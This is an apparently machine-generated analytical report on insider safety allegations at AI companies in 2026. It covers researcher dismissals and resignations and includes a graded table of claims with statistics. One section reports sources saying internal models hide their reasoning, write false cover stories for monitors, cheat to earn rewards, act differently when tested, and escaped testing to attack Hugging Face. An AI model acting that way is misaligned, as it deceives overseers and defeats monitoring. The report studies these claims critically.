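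Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three fired safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later called this a "pattern of misconduct". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as adding on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies or the information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which rules the three had broken.

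Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company's safety committees. They denied dealing with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about a technique that made OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their work, because they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

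#### The reasons OpenAI gave them

The three describe different reasons for their dismissals, so one verdict can't cover all of them.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, quoted by Koch, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says her dismissal was about an executive's email account.

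OpenAI had given Wang access to the account for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox looking the same as her own, so she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes. Her story should be the easiest of the three to check, because OpenAI presumably has her request to IT, a log of when she opened the message, and her report to the executive. If the times match her story, OpenAI would need another reason to call this misconduct.

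The claim that OpenAI dismissed people for contact with outside safety groups therefore rests on Korbak and Balesni. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside groups "could be next", but the reason she says OpenAI gave her was unrelated to such contact. She may think the email was a pretext, but showing that would take separate evidence.

OpenAI told Fortune about the misconduct without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's report, a spokesperson said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that such sharing was part of the charge, but it is a second-hand paraphrase and too weak to count as an admission. It still puts the two sides closer than their public statements do, since both may accept that outside contact played a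 part but disagree about whether the rules allowed it.

#### METR and the Signal chats

It also matters which outsiders OpenAI had in mind, because Korbak's assignment to work with METR would not automatically have covered private chats with someone at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The Democrats' letter says that OpenAI reportedly looked through the researchers' personal phones and found a disappearing-messages setting in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood at the time, on the messaging app Signal.

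Balesni's work on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable was a possible reason for such contacts. The letter argues that this work required extensive communication with outsiders to succeed. It says that he coordinated with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. If so, several senior people could confirm it, and at least some of them presumably still work at OpenAI.

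A company investigating a leak will be suspicious of staff who use disappearing messages, but many people turn them on for ordinary privacy, and researchers discussing a security incident have a particular reason not to leave old messages on a phone. If the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show what, if anything, the researchers gave away, so Greenblatt's sworn account would help.

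The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Since Balesni did share edited documents, the dispute may depend on whether his edits removed enough. Settling that would require comparing the documents with the company's rules, which the two sides describe differently. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Dated copies of the policies could show who is right. If there was no settled rule in August, it would be hard to call an action that month a clear violation, but Korbak also couldn't point to a rule that permitted it.

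#### Whether OpenAI was punishing them

Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three employees for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI denies this. An internal memo attributed to one of its research leaders praised the employees' contributions to AI safety and said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The timing of the dismissals makes people suspicious. All three had posted on X in September, either calling for AI companies to slow down or drawing attention to safety problems. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Koch notes that the dismissals came less than three weeks later, two days after Brockman signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

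But OpenAI can point out that many of its staff hold the same views. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that popularized Wang's term for controlling the speed of AI development, so agreeing with it can hardly have been enough to get someone dismissed. A company dealing with a serious security failure also has good reason to control who hears about it, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions.

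The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That hasn't happened. In November, OpenAI announced that METR and three other groups, including Apollo Research, were working on site. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo. The announcement fits OpenAI's claim that it objected to how the three researchers handled information, not to outside scrutiny. It would also fit if OpenAI welcomes evaluators it has under contract but punishes staff who talk to them informally.

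The case resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, when OpenAI also accused a safety researcher of sharing a document with outsiders and he also said it was harmless. Staff who work with outside safety groups have more chances to break confidentiality rules than most of their colleagues, so two similar disputes don't show that OpenAI uses leak investigations to remove critics. Testing for bias would require knowing how OpenAI treats engineers or salespeople who share comparable material.

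The Democrats asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Specific answers with the policies attached, rather than another general assurance, would resolve much of this dispute.

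The researchers also say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and some of those colleagues may have told them so. OpenAI has committed to tracking the concerns employees report, so it could compare the number before and after 1 October. A fall would support their claim, but a rise could mean either that staff felt safe or that they had more to report.

#### An earlier dismissal

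OpenAI had also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. This report does not grade the discrimination claim because it does not concern a safety process. It would if records showed that the complaint against her appeared only after she had objected to the plan, or that managers had discussed the complaint and her objection together.

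### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking the care he thought necessary. The main event he cited was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

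The company has admitted that event. How much care is enough is a matter of judgment, and the passages Constantin quotes don't mention a specific skipped test or ignored memo that someone could check. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. This implies that its safeguards could be improved, but not that Robinson's overall verdict is right.

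Robinson also recommended that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants by using layers of backup and planning slowly and carefully, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Backup layers are especially useful when nobody can predict the failure, and at Hugging Face one more barrier might have been enough. The advice may therefore suit AI companies even though their researchers are still discovering what their models can do, while nuclear engineers mostly know how a reactor can fail.

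### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some wanted the companies to stop releasing their best models to the public, and others thought they should stop training new ones. The article makes claims about staff opinion, the models' behavior and the executives' intentions, and the evidence for each is different.

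#### What staff believe

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and more than enough to establish that some insiders hold this view, since people know their own opinions best. It is weaker evidence that "many" employees at the two companies hold it, because some of the sources were outside both companies and a reporter looking into safety fears will tend to hear from people who have them.

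The 394 signatures on the pacing petition are better evidence of how widespread the concern is at OpenAI, because employees had to add their own names. Still, a person can want the industry to slow down without thinking a particular finished model is too dangerous to release. Some of the sources expected researchers to find a way to control the models, and others were not convinced.

In September, Anthropic alignment lead Evan Hubinger said something similar under his own name, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An anonymous survey at each company, with a question about a named model, would show how many colleagues agree, and OpenAI and Anthropic could run one in an afternoon.

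#### What the models do

Mills' sources say that the strongest internal models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in tests, and that some hide their reasoning entirely or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The article gives reinforcement learning as one cause. In this training method, a model tries things out and is rewarded for passing tests, so a capable model may learn that cheating also earns the reward.

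Researchers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what leads to the action. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor may see nothing wrong in the text even when the action is harmful.

There is public evidence that this safeguard has weakened at OpenAI. Koch reports that the company's own paper on GPT-6 Astra describes the model as harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the ability to monitor models this way is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Korbak had worked on finding out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. The company's own statements therefore confirm the narrow claim that newer OpenAI models are harder to monitor.

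The claim that models deliberately deceive is stronger than the claim that they leave out reasoning steps. A model can omit steps because it no longer needs to write them out. A false cover story is worse, because it would mislead a monitor who reads every word. Only unnamed sources say that the strongest internal models produce such stories. The evaluators now working at OpenAI may be able to settle the matter there if they can publish transcripts alongside records of what the model did.

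Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said in September that models were getting better at recognizing when people were watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). If that is right, good test results are weaker evidence that a model is safe, so the staff's doubts could be reasonable even about a model that passed every test.

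The Hugging Face break-in shows that the danger is more than theoretical, since unreleased models were responsible. It also complicates the staff's complaint, because the models attacked another company from inside OpenAI's testing systems, and withholding them from the public did not prevent the attack. Anthropic made the same point when it told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself.

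#### What executives will choose

Researchers told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their leaders were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. The first claim is a prediction that can't be graded yet, and the second is an opinion about other people's state of mind.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. After Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised not to speed up training and deployment without enough confidence that the models were safe and under human control, and said he would not yield to commercial or political pressure to do so.

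OpenAI's recent decisions are mixed evidence. Koch says that the company released GPT-6 Astra two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race toward models that nobody can monitor. But around the beginning of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's safety tests. The Democrats' letter also says that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The last two decisions required OpenAI to give something up, which counts against the most cynical version of the prediction.

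But a company might have other reasons to hold a model back. It can make money without a public release by using the model for its own research or selling access to the results. Axios describes one option in which companies keep their best models to themselves and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. The most informative case would be a model that failed its tests shortly before a rival's launch, when the company had no other use for it and would clearly lose customers by withholding it. Board minutes from that week would show what the executives considered.

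### The resignations at Anthropic

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation in a public letter. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that he was one of several researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic that month with warnings about risk. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also said he had repeatedly seen, at Anthropic and in his own life, how hard it was to let values govern actions.

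Sharma did not say in the letter that Anthropic had skipped a review, broken a promise or released a model against advice. The remark about values might refer to a specific decision, but Sharma did not identify one, so outsiders cannot check it.

About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training even if its rivals did not. Since 2023, its safety policy had required it to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate protections in place first. The company now argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. This is a serious argument, because the remaining developers would set the pace and Anthropic would have less influence over safety standards. The counterargument is that a promise to pause is useful mainly when competitors are moving fast, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors.

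The policy change fits Sharma's remark about values and actions, but it does not prove he was right. A military contract, a rushed launch, another resignation or a disappointing safety report would also have fitted. At least one such event is likely at a large AI company within a few weeks of any resignation.

Some invented figures show how little a fitting event can add. Suppose that news of this sort would follow 95% of well-founded general warnings within a month, but also 80% of baseless ones. Someone who started out undecided, at 50%, should then raise the chance that the warning was well founded only to about 54%:

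0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Now suppose that Sharma had written that Anthropic was about to abandon its promise to pause. Such an exact prediction might come true 60% of the time if he had inside knowledge and 2% of the time if he was guessing:

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97

A later event can lend a little support to a general warning, but it can't confirm a claim that wasn't part of the warning. If evidence showed that Sharma had seen a draft of the new policy and objected to it before he resigned, that would connect his warning to the policy change, and his objection would be a specific claim that could be checked. The policy change itself doesn't need an insider's confirmation, because Anthropic announced it.

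In September another researcher left Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. This warning is more specific than Sharma's about what people in the industry think, and it has some support. That month Hubinger wrote that there was a nonzero chance AI would destroy humanity within a decade. But "nonzero" could mean one in three or one in a million, so the word doesn't show how worried he was.

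Amodei also published an essay that September calling on the industry to slow down so researchers could develop effective safeguards, and Altman backed the plan. A company's head may agree with departing staff that AI is dangerous but disagree about what the company should do. Critics see a contradiction in warning about a technology while building it. Anthropic has long answered that if others will build the technology anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders. That argument depends on how much Anthropic influences its rivals, and neither resignation is evidence of that.

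### xAI's safety staff

In February 2026 The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with xAI, that only two or three people had worked on the company's safety team for most of 2025. A former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead" organization at xAI. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at his companies, not the task of a department that existed to reassure outsiders.

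In his reply, Musk defended having a small safety team or none and did not dispute the number. A company can make safe products without a separate safety department if every engineer is responsible for safety and has time to work on it. But somebody still has to test the whole product, and an engineer with a launch deadline is badly placed to decide whether the launch should wait.

The Post's number depends on who counts as safety staff. CNN reported in January that three people who had worked on safety at xAI had announced their departures. If the Post's number is right and both reports used the same definition, xAI lost nearly the whole team. More likely, one report also counted people who trained the model to behave well as part of another job. xAI could resolve this by publishing a 2025 staff list with job descriptions, which would not reveal technical secrets. Until then, the number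 remains contested because it comes only from unnamed people.

The word "dead" is too vague to grade, but the idea behind it can be tested by checking whether the safety staff could delay a launch. Campbell's testimony that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's doesn't help test it, since she had worked only at OpenAI and called her opinion speculative.

A failure in the company's product gives some indirect evidence. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok did so, in some cases with pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days. In January xAI first limited image editing on X to paying users and then said that it had blocked edits that put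 real people in revealing clothes.

This confirms that Grok's safeguards failed, and the later restrictions suggest that xAI could have prevented many of the images. People had used AI tools to make fake nude pictures for years, so a basic review before launch should have considered the risk. But the episode doesn't show how many people worked on safety. Large teams can miss obvious problems too, and managers can ignore them. Microsoft had far more people working on responsible AI in 2024, and its Copilot Designer still produced sexualized pictures from harmless prompts.

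The launch records for Grok's image editor would be the best evidence for checking the former employees' complaint about the standing of safety staff. The complaint would be largely right if nobody assessed the risk of fake nude pictures, or if a manager overruled a warning about it. If xAI did a serious review and expected its filters to work, the failure would be technical, and the complaint would need other support.

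## Which kinds of claims held up

The insider claims from 2022 to 2026 split into 58 graded parts, which the table groups by kind. The year is when the event happened. "Event" includes missing approvals and broken rules, and "resources" means staff and compute. "Leaders" covers what leaders said, withheld or knew. "Warning" covers whether staff gave a warning and how managers handled it, and "harm" includes danger and faulty products.

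A source counts as named if at least one insider publicly stood behind the allegation. "None" means no insider is known to have made the allegation publicly, either because the company disclosed the matter itself or because readers tend to infer the allegation. The time runs from when an insider first made the allegation, publicly or under oath, to when evidence settled it.

| Part | Company | Year | Kind | Source | Grade | What settled it | Time |
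|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot test in India | Microsoft | 2022 | Event | Named | Confirmed | Company statement | Already public |
| The chatbot used GPT-4 | Microsoft | 2022 | Event | Named | Confirmed | Admission | 3 days |
| No safety board approval | Microsoft | 2022 | Event | Named | Confirmed | Admission and testimony | About 2 years |
| Q* existed | OpenAI | 2023 | Event | Unnamed | Confirmed | Altman's remark | About a week |
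| Exit contracts threatened equity | OpenAI | 2024 | Event | Named | Confirmed | Documents and admission | Days |
| Later test rated GPT-4o above "medium" | OpenAI | 2024 | Event | Unnamed | Confirmed | Admission | Same article |
| Testers had earlier versions | OpenAI | 2025 | Event | Unnamed | Confirmed | System cards | Already public |
| GPT-4 Turbo skipped review | OpenAI | 2023 | Event | Named | Contested | – | – |
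| Lawyers had Jones delete a letter | Microsoft | 2023 | Event | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Party invitations preceded tests | OpenAI | 2024 | Event | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| GPT-4o launch broke the framework | OpenAI | 2024 | Event | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Promised tests left out | OpenAI | 2025 | Event | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Dismissed researchers kept to the rules | OpenAI | 2026 | Event | Named | Contested | – | – |
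| GPT-4o's final tests took a week | OpenAI | 2024 | Schedule | Unnamed | Confirmed | Admission | Same article |
| Outside testing shrank | OpenAI | 2025 | Schedule | Unnamed | Confirmed | System cards | Same month |
| Under a week with o3 | OpenAI | 2025 | Schedule | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Superalignment short of compute | OpenAI | 2023 | Resources | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Team got far below 20% | OpenAI | 2023 | Resources | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
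| Shortage grew after November 2023 | OpenAI | 2023 | Resources | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Better chips went to products | OpenAI | 2023 | Resources | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Half the long-term safety staff left | OpenAI | 2024 | Resources | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Two or three safety staff | xAI | 2025 | Resources | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Compute promise broken | OpenAI | 2023 | Resources | Unnamed | Open | – | – |
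| Altman cited legal clearance to Murati | OpenAI | 2023 | Leaders | Named | Confirmed | Testimony | 7 months |
| Outside directors not told of ChatGPT | OpenAI | 2022 | Leaders | Named | Confirmed | Testimony | About 2 years |
| Altman hid the India test | OpenAI | 2022 | Leaders | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Altman said features had approval | OpenAI | 2022 | Leaders | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
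| Lawyers gave no clearance | OpenAI | 2023 | Leaders | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Altman knew of the equity threat | OpenAI | 2024 | Leaders | None | Contested | – | – |
| Manager changed Bard's evaluation | Google | 2023 | Warning | Unnamed | Confirmed | Her reply | Same article |
| Copilot Designer kept on sale | Microsoft | 2024 | Warning | Named | Confirmed | Jones' letters, product still available | Same day |
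| Testers doubted ChatGPT update | OpenAI | 2025 | Warning | None | Confirmed | Company review | Self-disclosed |
| OpenAI overruled them | OpenAI | 2025 | Warning | None | Confirmed | Company review | Self-disclosed |
| Staff suggested calling police | OpenAI | 2025 | Warning | Unnamed | Confirmed | Company statement | Same month |
| Letter about Q* | OpenAI | 2023 | Warning | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
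| Manager cut advice to block Bard | Google | 2023 | Warning | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| She played down risks | Google | 2023 | Warning | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| She overruled reviewers | Google | 2023 | Warning | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Leaders refused to call police | OpenAI | 2025 | Warning | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Staff warned of weak monitoring | OpenAI | 2026 | Warning | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
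| Altman meant to deceive | OpenAI | 2023 | Motive | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Memo led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal | OpenAI | 2024 | Motive | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Launch date chosen to upstage Google | OpenAI | 2024 | Motive | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Outside contacts led to dismissals | OpenAI | 2026 | Motive | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Researchers dismissed over safety | OpenAI | 2026 | Motive | Named | Contested | – | – |
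| Many staff doubt safe release | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2026 | Motive | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Safety had no standing | xAI | 2025 | Motive | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
| Executives will choose profits | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2026 | Motive | Unnamed | Open | – | – |
| Harmful pictures from harmless prompts | Microsoft | 2024 | Harm | Named | Confirmed | Reporters' tests | Days |
| Newer models harder to monitor | OpenAI | 2026 | Harm | Named | Confirmed | Company paper | Already public |
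| India test did harm | Microsoft | 2022 | Harm | None | Contested | – | – |
| Jones' technique beat filters | Microsoft | 2023 | Harm | Named | Contested | – | – |
| Security too weak against spies | OpenAI | 2023 | Harm | Named | Contested | – | – |
| GPT-4o unsafe at release | OpenAI | 2024 | Harm | None | Contested | – | – |
| Differences between versions mattered | OpenAI | 2025 | Harm | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |
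| Heeding testers would have prevented harm | OpenAI | 2025 | Harm | None | Contested | – | – |
| Police call would have prevented shooting | OpenAI | 2025 | Harm | None | Contested | – | – |
| Models hide reasoning or invent stories | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2026 | Harm | Unnamed | Contested | – | – |

### Counts by kind

| Kind | Confirmed | Contested | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event or missing approval | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
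| Schedule or number | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Resources | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| What leaders said | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Warning | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Motive or culture | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Harm or danger | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 18 | 38 | 2 | 58 |

Claims about motives are hard to confirm. The empty cell for resources is more surprising, because a team's share of compute is a matter of fact, like the length of a test. OpenAI publishes a good deal about outside testing in its system cards but keeps its compute budgets private. Whether a claim can be confirmed seems to depend less on its subject than on whether anyone outside the company can see the record.

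In 13 of the 18 confirmed parts, the deciding evidence was something the company or one of its leaders said or published. Court testimony decided three more, one of them together with an admission. Only the two parts about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, could be confirmed without court testimony or a company statement.

Most confirmations also came quickly. For five parts, the company had already published the fact or disclosed it unprompted, and ten more were confirmed within about a month. The remaining three took between seven months and about two years, and all three depended on *Musk v. Altman*. About two dozen of the contested parts are more than a year old and may stay contested until there is another lawsuit.

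### Events and their meaning

The first five kinds of claims in the table of counts are about what happened, and the last two are about what it meant. Excluding the open parts, later evidence confirmed 16 of 39 claims about what happened (41%) and 2 of 17 claims about what it meant (12%).

If the 18 confirmed grades were shuffled at random among the 56 parts, the 17 parts about meaning would receive two or fewer about 3% of the time, so the gap is probably not just luck. The two confirmed parts under "harm" describe how a product behaves, and someone could reasonably call them events. That would widen the gap, with 18 of 41 parts about events confirmed and 0 of 15 about meaning.

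The grading rules explain part of the gap, because a document can easily show a date, but people seldom write down a discreditable motive. Sworn testimony doesn't help much with claims about culture either. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's alleged dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice reported. Her testimony is evidence of what the directors heard, but it doesn't establish whether the culture was toxic.

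Claims about culture can be settled if an investigator has enough access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks complaints that nuclear plant workers are afraid to raise safety concerns. Its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* lists such complaints about the operations department at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida as substantiated. AI companies have no comparable regulator, so a similar complaint about xAI or OpenAI stays contested even if it is true.

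How widely a claim spreads has little to do with how well anyone can check it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave a warning that was too general to include in the table. His posts still reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

### Named and unnamed sources

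Claims from named insiders held up somewhat better. Of their 22 parts, 9 are confirmed (41%), compared with 7 of the 27 settled or contested parts from unnamed sources (26%). Randomly shuffling the grades would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

Part of the gap between named insiders and unnamed sources is because unnamed sources can't testify in court and stay unnamed. Without the three parts that depended on testimony, 6 of the named insiders' 19 parts (32%) were confirmed, which is hardly better than the rate for unnamed sources. Three of the named insiders' nine confirmations also come from a single claim, Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the India test.

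Kokotajlo's account was second-hand. In the New York Times article that NZ Herald reprinted, he said he "was told" that Microsoft had not obtained approval, and that some employees believed the chatbot contained GPT-4. At the time, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed, since this was his only specific complaint in the Times article and Microsoft denied it.

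Research on company hotlines suggests that people are too quick to dismiss second-hand reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies, and wrote in CFO that employers were almost 50% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Their 2019 paper, *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, suggests that people passing on what they heard are less likely to be acting in their own interest, while first-hand complaints take more sorting to find the real problems. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, a later paper by Stubben, Burris and colleagues in the Academy of Management Journal, also found that managers were more likely to believe second-hand reports and act on them.

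These studies measure managers' conclusions, which can be wrong, so they don't undermine the rule that testimony must be first-hand to confirm a claim.

### How the companies replied

The next table counts distinct replies instead of parts, because one reply often covered several parts. A dispute can appear in more than one row.

| Reply | Count | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Denied the claim | 9 | GPT-4 in India; Bard's risks; Jones' technique; Altman's intent toward the board; his knowledge of the exit terms; Aschenbrenner's dismissal; better chips for products; GPT-4o's launch date; the 2026 dismissals |
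| Disputed its meaning | 11 | The reviewers' role at Google; Jones' choice of channel; who the 20% was for; whether a week of tests was enough; the later persuasion test; shorter outside testing; specially trained versions; earlier versions; the threshold for calling the police; xAI's staffing; whether withholding a model makes it safe |
| Later reversed a statement or decision | 5 | GPT-4 in India; the exit terms; Copilot Designer's filters; the flattering update; the police threshold |

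Companies more often argued about what a fact meant than denied it. Some of those arguments were good, and several claims became much weaker once the company explained the circumstances. But a company that argues a one-week test was long enough has effectively accepted that the test lasted one week.

Five of the nine denials concern someone's motive or knowledge, which outsiders can rarely check. The other four concern things that someone could check against a log or document. Microsoft's denial about India was the broadest of these. Its spokesman said the tests had used no OpenAI models at all, and the denial held up for no more than three days. The other three concern Bard's risk evaluation, Jones' technique and the chips assigned to the Superalignment team. The companies have not published records that prove these denials right, though they may still be true. One failure in four cases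 is too little evidence to judge how reliable company denials are.

Only the India case involved retracting a factual statement. In the other four reversals, the company changed its conduct. This suggests insiders had identified something worth fixing, but it does not prove every detail of their complaints.

### How little a small sample proves

Suppose that insiders made ten claims of some kind and eight were confirmed. It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of such claims are true, but ten cases leave a great deal to luck. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the result. The version named after the statistician Edwin Wilson uses this formula, where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96:

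(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, this becomes:

(0.992 ± 0.314) ÷ 1.384 = 0.49 to 0.94

Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 94%. The simpler formula in many textbooks would put the upper limit at about 105%, which is impossible. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the simple formula is unreliable even where textbooks call it safe, and recommended Wilson's interval as one of two good choices for small samples.

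The counts here are even less conclusive. Two of the three schedule claims were confirmed, which gives a range of 21% to 94%. None of the six resource claims were, which gives 0% to 39%. These ranges overlap, so the table can't establish that insiders are more reliable about schedules than about compute. Of all 56 parts, 18 were confirmed, which gives 21% to 45%.

#### Parts that rise and fall together

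Even that range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. Microsoft's admission that it had used GPT-4 in India, for example, also largely confirmed that there had been a test. The three parts about the test depend largely on the same insider, company and evidence. Separate claims can share a source too, as when Ilya Sutskever's memo repeated what Mira Murati had told him about GPT-4 Turbo.

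The 58 parts come from about 16 episodes, if everything Altman allegedly told or hid from colleagues, apart from the India test, counts as one. Statisticians can estimate how much information such clustering costs by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Here *m* is the average number of parts per episode, about 3.5, and *r* measures how strongly the results within an episode move together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The true value of *r* is unknown. If it were 0.5, the 56 parts would carry about as much information as 25 independent ones:

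56 ÷ (1 + 2.5 × 0.5) ≈ 25

The range for the overall share would then widen to between 17% and 52%.

Counting by episode also changes the headline result. Insiders were right about at least one point in 11 of the 16 episodes, or 69%, with a range of 44% to 86%. None of the 11 has been confirmed in full. Both the 69% and the 32% are accurate, so critics and defenders of the companies could each cite the figure that suits them.

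### What could distort the record

The way these claims reached the public pushes the confirmed share up, and confidence intervals don't correct for that. Editors usually want a second source or a document before they print an allegation about a powerful company, so published claims start out better supported than the average complaint inside the company. In three of the confirmed parts, the article that reported the allegation also reported the concession.

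Failed claims also tend to disappear, because a reporter who finds that a tip is wrong will usually drop the story and the insider has little reason to mention it again. This further raises the confirmed share and helps explain why the table contains no refuted claims. Successful or dramatic claims get repeated. Fortune (2025) noted that much of the material in a large compilation of allegations about OpenAI had already appeared in the media. The table counts each allegation once so that repetition doesn't inflate the totals.

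The companies' control over documents reduces both the number of claims that are confirmed and the number that are refuted. A company will seldom volunteer proof of its own failing, but it may also withhold files that would clear it, because personnel records are private and test logs can contain trade secrets. Confirmations are probably reduced more than refutations, since a company has more to gain from releasing a document that helps it.

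OpenAI has released internal records when they suited its case. The New Yorker reported that the company had recorded a director's vote on its corporate structure as an abstention although, according to notes from the time, he had voted no. OpenAI responded by giving the magazine the minutes, according to a passage Zvi quotes. The minutes recorded an abstention, but the dispute was about whether they were accurate.

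OpenAI accounts for 41 of the 58 parts, and three more concern OpenAI and Anthropic together. The company went through a trial that put its former leaders under oath, and it publishes system cards that outsiders can compare with insiders' claims. Both raise the number of confirmed claims against it. A company that published nothing and faced no such trial would have fewer confirmed failings in a table like this one, whatever happened inside it.

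The way the claims were divided also lowers the confirmed share. The table includes five contested parts that no insider claimed, four of them about harm or danger, mainly because readers tend to assume them. The two parts that OpenAI disclosed about its ChatGPT update raise the share. Without all seven, 16 of 49 parts (33%) are confirmed, so including them hardly changes the overall share. It matters more for harm, where leaving them out would raise the confirmed share from 2 of 10 to 2 of 6.

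### Internal reports at other employers

The largest available comparison comes from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for employers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median organization substantiated 44% of the allegations it resolved, down from a record 46% the year before. The middle 80% of organizations substantiated between 8% and 83%.

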